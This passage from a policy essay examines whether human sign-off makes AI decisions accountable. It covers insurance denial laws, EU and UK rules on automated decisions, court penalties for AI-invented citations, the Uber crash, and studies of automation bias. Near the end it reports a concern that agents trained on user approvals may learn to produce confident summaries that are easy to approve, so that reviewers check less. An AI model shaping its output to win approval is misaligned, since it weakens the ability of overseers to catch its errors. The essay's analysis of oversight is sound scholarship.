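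Barrett's case for the bill is close to the accountability argument. He writes in *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Tom Barrett, 2026) that patients should be confident that a qualified medical professional is "ultimately accountable" for these decisions. Yet the sponsors' summaries list no penalty for a professional who signs without reviewing the case. They also mention no requirement that reviewers form a view before seeing the AI's answer, though such a requirement might be the most direct way to make a review independent.

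A narrower bill for Medicare Advantage comes closer to personal liability. *Conaway and Murphy Introduce Bill to Protect Patients from AI-Assisted Insurance Denials* (Office of Rep. Herb Conaway, 2026) describes a requirement that physicians attest that they used independent medical judgement and that AI did not generate or dictate a refusal of coverage. A doctor would find a false attestation harder to defend than a mistaken judgement. LeadingAge's *New Bill Aims to Rein in AI-Driven MA Prior Authorization Denials* adds that federal officials could inspect insurers' employee practices and how often their refusals are overturned, which would help investigators find reviewers who sign whatever the software produces.

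### Automated decisions in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is a refused loan, but the right applies to far more than lending or health care.

The right has exceptions when full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information such as health data. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In these cases Article 22 creates work only when somebody complains. It will create very little if Europeans object to automated decisions as rarely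 as Americans appeal refused claims.

Companies could also use the word "solely" to avoid the law, by having an employee approve every automated decision. European data protection regulators reject this in their guidance. The employee's involvement must be meaningful, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score and got only general information. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The German court hearing the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws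 strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company could have given the applicant a proper answer, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

The judgment makes it harder to comply with the law just by having a person sign off. If an insurer's doctor accepts nearly every draft, a court could apply the same reasoning and treat the draft as the decision. That would extend the ruling, though, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, while the doctor works for the insurer. The judgment doesn't force companies to employ more reviewers, since a company whose scores count as decisions can look for an exception instead.

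Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies may now make most significant decisions automatically without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it, and have a human intervene if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use health data, so the change would affect a refused knee operation less than a refused loan.

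### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act is the only one of these binding rules that expressly requires the human overseer to have training. This requirement applies to systems that the EU classes as high-risk, including many that companies use in hiring, education and credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

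Neither article generally requires a person to examine each case. An overseer could watch a hiring system's overall results and intervene only when something looked wrong. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows some exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

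A private insurer's decision to refuse to pay for an operation probably falls outside the high-risk list. The list covers the pricing of health insurance and public authorities' decisions about eligibility for health services, but not private insurers' handling of claims. Such a refusal would still fall under the GDPR.

The oversight rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to launch early and avoid such changes. Public authorities' systems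 must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The amendments also allow the European Commission to limit Article 14 for AI in some regulated products if other EU law gives equal protection. The list of provisions it can limit this way does not include Article 26.

### A voluntary framework and a ban on AI therapy

Singapore has chosen to advise companies on AI agents without making a new law. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework recommends that organisations decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, particularly those with serious or irreversible effects, and then check whether the approvals remain effective. It imposes no penalties and leaves each organisation to decide how many actions need approval, but organisations remain responsible under existing law for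 what their agents do.

Illinois went much further with therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, passed in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Violations can cost up to $10,000 each. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) describe further state restrictions on AI in therapy, but also note that Utah and other states have created programmes to test AI in health care. Colorado will bar insurers from covering psychotherapy delivered by AI.

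The Illinois law protects more human work than the insurance laws because it covers the whole service, not just refusals. But it applies only to therapy, and someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot may have much the same conversation with no professional involved.

| Rule | Trigger | Who qualifies | What the person must do | Record | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and circumstances | Written reasons; reviewer's name and telephone number | Fines on the insurer |
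| Washington SB 5395 | Refusing prior authorisation as medically unnecessary | Licensed physician or health professional | Consider the same three things | Reviewer's credentials; yearly share of refusals aided by AI | Action by the state regulator against the insurer |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Refusing care as medically unnecessary | Health professional with relevant expertise | Review the refusal in light of individual circumstances | Written reasons | Federal sanctions on the insurer |
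| Doctors Not AI Act (proposed) | Refusing care on medical grounds | Licensed professional with appropriate expertise | Review the case independently, without presuming the AI is right | AI output and role; reviewer's credentials | None listed in sponsors' summaries |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Using a high-risk system | People with competence, training and authority | Monitor the system and intervene where necessary | System logs for at least six months | Fines on companies of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
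| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Someone with authority and competence to change it | Reconsider when the person asks, if an exception applies | Information about the logic involved | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No qualification specified | Intervene when the person asks | Information about the decision | Fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
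| Singapore framework (voluntary) | Serious or irreversible action by an agent | Person chosen by the organisation | Approve the action at a set checkpoint | Organisation's own checks | None |
| Illinois therapy law | AI recommendation or treatment plan in therapy | Licensed professional | Review and approve it | Written consent if AI is used in recorded sessions | Up to $10,000 per violation |

### Federal attempts to override the states

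Congress or the courts might override the US state laws. Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but failed. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that restricted state AI regulation and created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state laws in court. The order cannot by itself repeal a state law. The administration has since asked Congress for legislation that would override "cumbersome" state rules on AI but keep general consumer protection laws. KFF treats it as an open question whether the insurance rules would survive.

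So far the pressure has not stopped the states. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 new laws on AI in health care across 22 states in 2026, out of more than 280 bills. *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026) describes Florida's Republican governor and Maryland's Democratic-led government as both opposed to Trump on the issue. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reported in December 2026 that states were still moving ahead because the federal government was struggling to produce its own rules.

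Congress could also replace the state rules with a national one. The Doctors Not AI Act has Republican sponsors, and it would apply its requirement to the self-funded plans that states cannot regulate. What a federal law requires therefore matters more to the accountability argument than whether it overrides the states.

### Time, workload and training

Most of these rules require a qualified person, and the US insurance laws usually require a licensed one. Few specify how long that person must spend on a case, how many cases they may handle in a day, or how they should learn to judge an AI system's output. A doctor who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, would breach California's duty of review. But the letters to patients would look the same as a careful doctor's, and SB 1120 does not require insurers to record the time spent on each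 case.

The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendments, organisations need only take measures to support the development of that understanding, and do not have to guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. Article 26 still separately requires trained overseers, but it does not set a syllabus, a number of hours or an examination.

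According to BillTrack50's summary, the Right to Override Act, a proposed US law, would require hospitals and health plans to train professionals in using AI and recognising its biases. It would also protect professionals from dismissal or demotion for overriding AI recommendations. That protection could matter to an insurer's doctor who costs the company money by overturning draft refusals.

Even this bill is about training people who are already qualified. None of these rules requires an insurer to help train new doctors.

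## Who is penalised when an approved output is wrong

The insurance laws mostly fine the insurer rather than the doctor who signed. Under other laws, when an approved output causes harm, the injured person or a regulator might pursue the person who signed it, that person's employer, the organisation that put the system to use (the deployer) or the company that built it (the developer). The accountability argument depends on penalties reaching the signer, because if they usually stop at a company, institutions can have someone to punish without employing a signer. Penalising a signer who could not have caught the error hurts that person without making the work more careful.

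### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have penalised many lawyers for signing AI output. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer can tell after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The signer has this duty even if another person or an AI wrote the text. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility, and the penalty must be no heavier than needed to deter a repetition.

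The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, did the research with ChatGPT, which generated several fake court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also generated. Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000 jointly, and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake decisions. OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, was not a party to the case and was not penalised.

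In England, the High Court dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025). In the first, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases on behalf of a homeless man. She denied using AI, and the court concluded that she had either used it or invented the cases deliberately. Another judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. In the second, a solicitor had filed a document with 18 non-existent cases, relying on research his client had done with AI. The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It could have treated the barrister's conduct as contempt of court but chose not to, partly because she was inexperienced and may have been poorly supervised. The judges also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that courts would in future ask what they had done to prevent such filings, which would extend the penalty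 to people who had never seen the document.

Penalties in the United States have also become heavier. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would be fewer earlier cases to cite. She did not penalise their firm, which had tried to prevent such misuse. In 2026, another federal judge barred a California attorney from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The attorney also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In extreme cases, English judges can refer a lawyer to the police, since deliberately deceiving a court can be a crime.

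Courts have consistently held lawyers responsible for AI errors they approved, and have not let them shift the blame to the software, a colleague or a client. This is the best evidence from practice for the accountability argument. The lawyers also had real control, because they chose the tool and could have looked up each case in a few minutes.

### Whether the rising count means that deterrence has failed

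Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide list of these decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The list had 1,352 cases by April 2026. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives a count of 1,545 on 4 June, and Hicks puts the count above 2,000 by mid-November. In Britain, Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

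Judging by these numbers, deterrence seems to be failing, but a running total would rise even if new cases were becoming less frequent. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, and calls that hope naive. Charlotin's list grew by at least three cases a day between April and early June 2026, and by at least 2.7 a day from then until mid-November. Because the November figure is only a minimum, these totals cannot show whether the pace rose or fell during the year. The British list grew quickly in the autumn, but it includes suspected cases, and some of the growth may be because judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

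Use of AI has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Nobody has counted how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so it isn't known what share of those filings are bad or whether lawyers have become more careful.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, not lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found this in 2025 for the US cases, and Hicks reports the same of the worldwide list. These people can lose their case or have to pay costs, but they have no law licence that could be taken away. Perhaps a thousand cases since 2023 have involved lawyers, and the United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers. Most lawyers who use AI have either checked its citations or not been caught.

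Still, if the threat of penalties worked as the theory describes, it should have almost eliminated this mistake. Checking a citation takes little effort, an opponent can easily expose a false one, and the penalty can damage a career. The lawyers who keep making the mistake may not be weighing the risk, because they trust the output or are too rushed to think about it. Heavier fines will do little to change the behaviour of a lawyer who sees no danger. The count shows that personal penalties leave some errors even where checking is easy, though it doesn't show that deterrence has failed. Checking is harder for an insurer's doctor, because no database lists which refusals are wrong.

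The duty to check citations does not necessarily create much work for people either. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and litigants who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. Other software can now catch much of this material. Charlotin offers an automated reference checker, and the Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, builds free tools that compare AI's work with real court records. A lawyer who fears a penalty can run such a tool before signing.

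Such a tool is less useful when the case exists but does not support the argument. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. The defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Finding that error requires reading and understanding the decisions, which is closer to the expert work that the accountability argument predicts. Such an error is also less likely to lead to a penalty, because a lawyer can defend a bad reading of a real case as a matter of opinion.

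### The safety driver and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. According to the police, she had been streaming a television programme on her phone.

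The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking and, some months earlier, had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

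The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation usually works. Managers could have reviewed video of their safety drivers but rarely did.

The penalties were less evenly divided. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Another prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and it sold its self-driving division in 2020. But no executive or engineer faced charges for the decisions that had made the car dangerous when its only operator was distracted.

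Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in the same way, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator has little control over the system but is the nearest person to it when it fails. Elish developed the idea partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing controls.

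Vasquez is an imperfect example, because watching the road was her job and police investigators concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Still, a person who is at fault can take more than their share of the blame. Vasquez answered for looking away, but no individual answered for a design that depended on the driver never looking away during hours of uneventful driving.

The lawyers in *Mata* controlled the whole process, so they were not in this position. An insurer's doctor could be in either position. A doctor with twenty minutes per file and access to the scans has as much control as Schwartz had. If the insurer allows one minute and shows only the AI's summary, the doctor is closer to Vasquez, and a penalty for approving a bad refusal would fall on someone who had no real chance of finding the error. The insurer might still want to employ this doctor, who would draw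 criticism away from its software and staffing. Moral crumple zones therefore create demand for human signers who are available to take the blame, whether or not they review well.

*Johnson v. Dunn* suggests how an organisation can protect itself. The court penalised the individuals who ignored the law firm's precautions, but not the firm, because those precautions were reasonable. That is fair if staff have time to follow the policy. But a hospital could adopt an equally strict policy, requiring doctors to verify every AI recommendation, and still give them too much work to do so.

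### When the company answers without a signer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow claims after travel, as another page of its website stated. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

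In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

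No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but Moffatt still won. The case shows that a customer can get compensation for an automated error that no person signed off on, at least when the company is easy to identify and can afford to pay. The precedent is modest, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and an airline would not have staff check every answer to avoid paying C$812. Even to avoid a larger award, it might only fix the chatbot or replace it with a better one.

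California has since written part of this principle into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

AB 316 weakens one reason for keeping a human signer, which is that injured people might have no one else to sue if companies could blame autonomous software. The law removes that defence without requiring a signer. Companies still have a reason to keep one, because they may still blame a human who approved the output. This does little for an insurer whose own employee signed, since employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work. A developer benefits much more when the signer works for its customer.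 It can sell an AI system on the condition that a doctor makes every final decision, then blame that doctor when a patient sues.

### Doctors who want to decide but limit what they answer for

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a family sued over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. An opinion article on the medical site KevinMD (2026) argues that developers deliberately use such terms to avoid liability, and quotes a typical disclaimer: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions."

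The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, wants to change this, and on 29 October 2026 it published a brief on liability for clinical AI. The brief assigns responsibility according to who has authority over a decision, who has the relevant information and who can prevent the harm. A doctor would answer for clinical judgement, a developer for the design of its product, and a hospital for how it chose and installed the system. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patients when much of what can go wrong is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets the indemnification clauses in developers' contracts, which determine who ultimately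 pays a claim.

Two weeks later, the AMA went further. Bettelheim reports that it called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Developers would have to carry enough insurance and disclose their products' limitations. A hospital or insurer that required doctors to use a particular product would answer for the harmful errors that resulted.

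Yet the AMA also insists that doctors must remain in charge. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* says that AI cannot be. Together, these positions would give doctors the exclusive right to make medical decisions while relieving them of some of the consequences. That is hard to reconcile with Phan's argument, which depends on professionals submitting to discipline in exchange for their exclusive rights.

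The AMA replies that liability should follow real control. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the association, told TechNation that placing all the liability for an algorithm's output on the end user "seems misguided", because the party best placed to prevent a problem is often the developer or the organisation that bought the technology. This is convincing in the examples Bettelheim gives. An AI system might misjudge how urgent a case is without the doctor knowing, or recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot verify. Punishing the doctor in these cases would create another moral crumple zone.

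But a shield for every doctor who uses a product "as intended" could also protect some careless ones. Suppose an AI system recommends a drug because of an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who is shown only the recommendation cannot see the mistake. If the screen also shows the diagnosis and its date, a rule based on control would hold a doctor who didn't look partly responsible. A shield might not, because this doctor also used the product as intended. Malpractice law already excuses doctors who took reasonable care, so a shield would help them only by sparing them the stress and expense of a lawsuit. Its reach would depend largely on how legislators defined intended use.

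Other parties also want someone else to carry the burden. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how their systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents medical device makers, opposes monitoring requirements it considers disproportionate to a product's risk. For now, contracts allocate much of the burden. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises health care organisations to use their buying power to negotiate indemnification, proof that the developer has adequate insurance, and the removal of disclaimers. A large hospital chain may be able to do that, but a doctor in a small practice probably has to accept the standard terms.

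If the AMA succeeds, doctors will still sign, because the law and their profession require it, but companies will bear more of the penalty for AI errors. Economists might welcome that, provided the companies can pay. It would weaken the accountability argument, though, since the person in the loop would no longer bear the full penalty. The control principle without a broad shield would weaken the argument less, because a doctor with the time and information to catch an error would still answer for missing it. To apply that principle to the insurer's doctor, a court would need to know how many minutes the doctor had for the file, whether the scans were available, and what happened to colleagues who overturned too many refusals.

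## How well human reviewers catch machine errors

A doctor with twenty minutes to read the file and access to the scans may still sign a bad refusal. The signature protects the patient only if the doctor can tell good output from bad, and reviewers fail at this in three ways. They follow the machine even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. They stop paying attention because the machine is rarely wrong. Or the machine's output draws on more knowledge than they have, so even careful reading doesn't help. The earlier calculation of the doctor's incentives assumed that a doctor who reads the file catches three in four wrong drafts, which experiments suggest is too high.

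### Following the machine when it is wrong

Specialists can follow a wrong suggestion even on a task they do every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The most experienced were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to get these cases right, which supports the claim that signing properly takes expertise, but they still got more than half of them wrong.

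Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically does not fully protect them from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training that included this skill. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors were offered sound recommendations for every case, and the other half were offered recommendations with planted errors in three of the six. Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group offered only sound recommendations and 73.3% in the group offered some with errors.

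These averages are 11.6 points apart, but the researchers report an adjusted difference of 14 points, which is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the groups had been alike in other ways that affect the score. The adjusted figure is larger perhaps because chance put slightly stronger doctors in the group with flawed advice. The plausible range is about 8 to 20 points. The estimate averages over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. The effect was probably larger among doctors who read the errors, because only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

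Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result does not show how much the training helped. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial also does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. But the trial measured how doctors respond to errors, and they may be more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model with a better record.

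Citations may help reviewers because they provide something to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors used an assistant called CORA, which searches medical sources and cites them. The doctors answered each question alone, looked at CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

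The citations made a large difference when CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These are small numbers, and a doctor who already wanted to switch may have been quicker to see support in a citation. The study also used a model, Llama 4 Scout, that was weaker than the best available. Still, the finding matters for insurance because an agent that drafts a refusal will normally quote a coverage rule. A real rule that does not fit the patient, like a real court decision that does not support a lawyer's argument, may persuade a doctor who would have spotted an invented rule.

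Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could hardly tell the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who had none, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison does not show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong.

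### Paying attention when errors are rare

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist, explained in "Ironies of Automation" why a more reliable machine can make its human supervisor less useful. Engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, if it goes wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a later commentary, quotes the conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore humanly impossible. Operators also get less practice at the job, so they are least prepared to take over when they are needed.

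Bainbridge was writing about people who watch instruments, whereas an insurer's doctor has to act on every file, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. But errors can be just as rare in files as on instruments. A doctor who reviews 50 files a day sees one wrong draft a day if 2 in 100 are wrong. If the agent improves until 2 in 1,000 are wrong, the doctor sees one every ten working days, after agreeing with about 499 others.

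People also seem to put in less effort when they know the machine is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applicants using AI. Recruiters with a high-quality system read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one.

Some reviewers do the opposite and try to check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer anyway, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred looking for the kinds of mistake the system tended to make, or focusing on borderline grades.

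In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026) argued that AI agents make it even harder for reviewers to catch errors. An agent takes many steps and produces more material than anyone can read as it works. It repeatedly asks for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue" and approve requests without paying attention. Experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If the agent's developers treat approvals as evidence of success when they train the next version, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and reviewers will then check even less.

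Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their position paper reviews other people's research and is more convincing about inattention than about lasting harm. Its claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" rests partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that this study had only 54 participants and that other researchers have published criticisms of its analysis.

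### When the system knows more than the reviewer

An attentive doctor can also make decisions worse, by overturning drafts that were right. Whether review improves accuracy depends on three quantities:

- *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of wrong drafts that the doctor corrects.
- *f* is the share of sound drafts that the doctor overturns by mistake.

Review improves accuracy only if *h* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong drafts the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of sound drafts the reviewer wrongly overturns. If 2 drafts in 100 are wrong and the doctor corrects three-quarters of them, review removes 1.5 errors per 100 drafts. A doctor who wrongly overturns more than about 1.5% of the sound drafts adds more errors than that. If only 2 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.15%,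 or one sound draft in 665, and few people are that consistent.

The harm done by each kind of error also matters. If a wrong refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrong approval, the doctor can overturn up to 15 correct refusals per 100 files before review does more harm than good. The insurance laws require review only of refusals, so they leave some room for mistaken overrides, which a doctor choosing between two treatments does not have.

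The largest body of evidence on combining people with AI comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI reduced its performance by 0.54. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* adds that the losses arose especially in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing does. Most of the experiments used simple systems that sorted cases into categories, and their results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models.

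Trials with language models show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it often did not use the better answer available to them.

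The same research group then tried to help doctors and AI work together better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-4 to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and criticise both. Among 70 US doctors, the average score was 75% without AI, 82% for those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and 85% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than either group that used it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial on treatment decisions in which doctors with GPT-4 took longer and scored higher than doctors without it, but again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

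The 2024 trial suggests that involving a doctor makes the results worse, while the later ones suggest that the doctor adds little. All three used GPT-4, and current models are considerably stronger, so a doctor should add even less on cases like these. But none of the trials tested review in the strict sense, because the doctors were making their own diagnoses with help from AI, not deciding whether to sign a finished draft.

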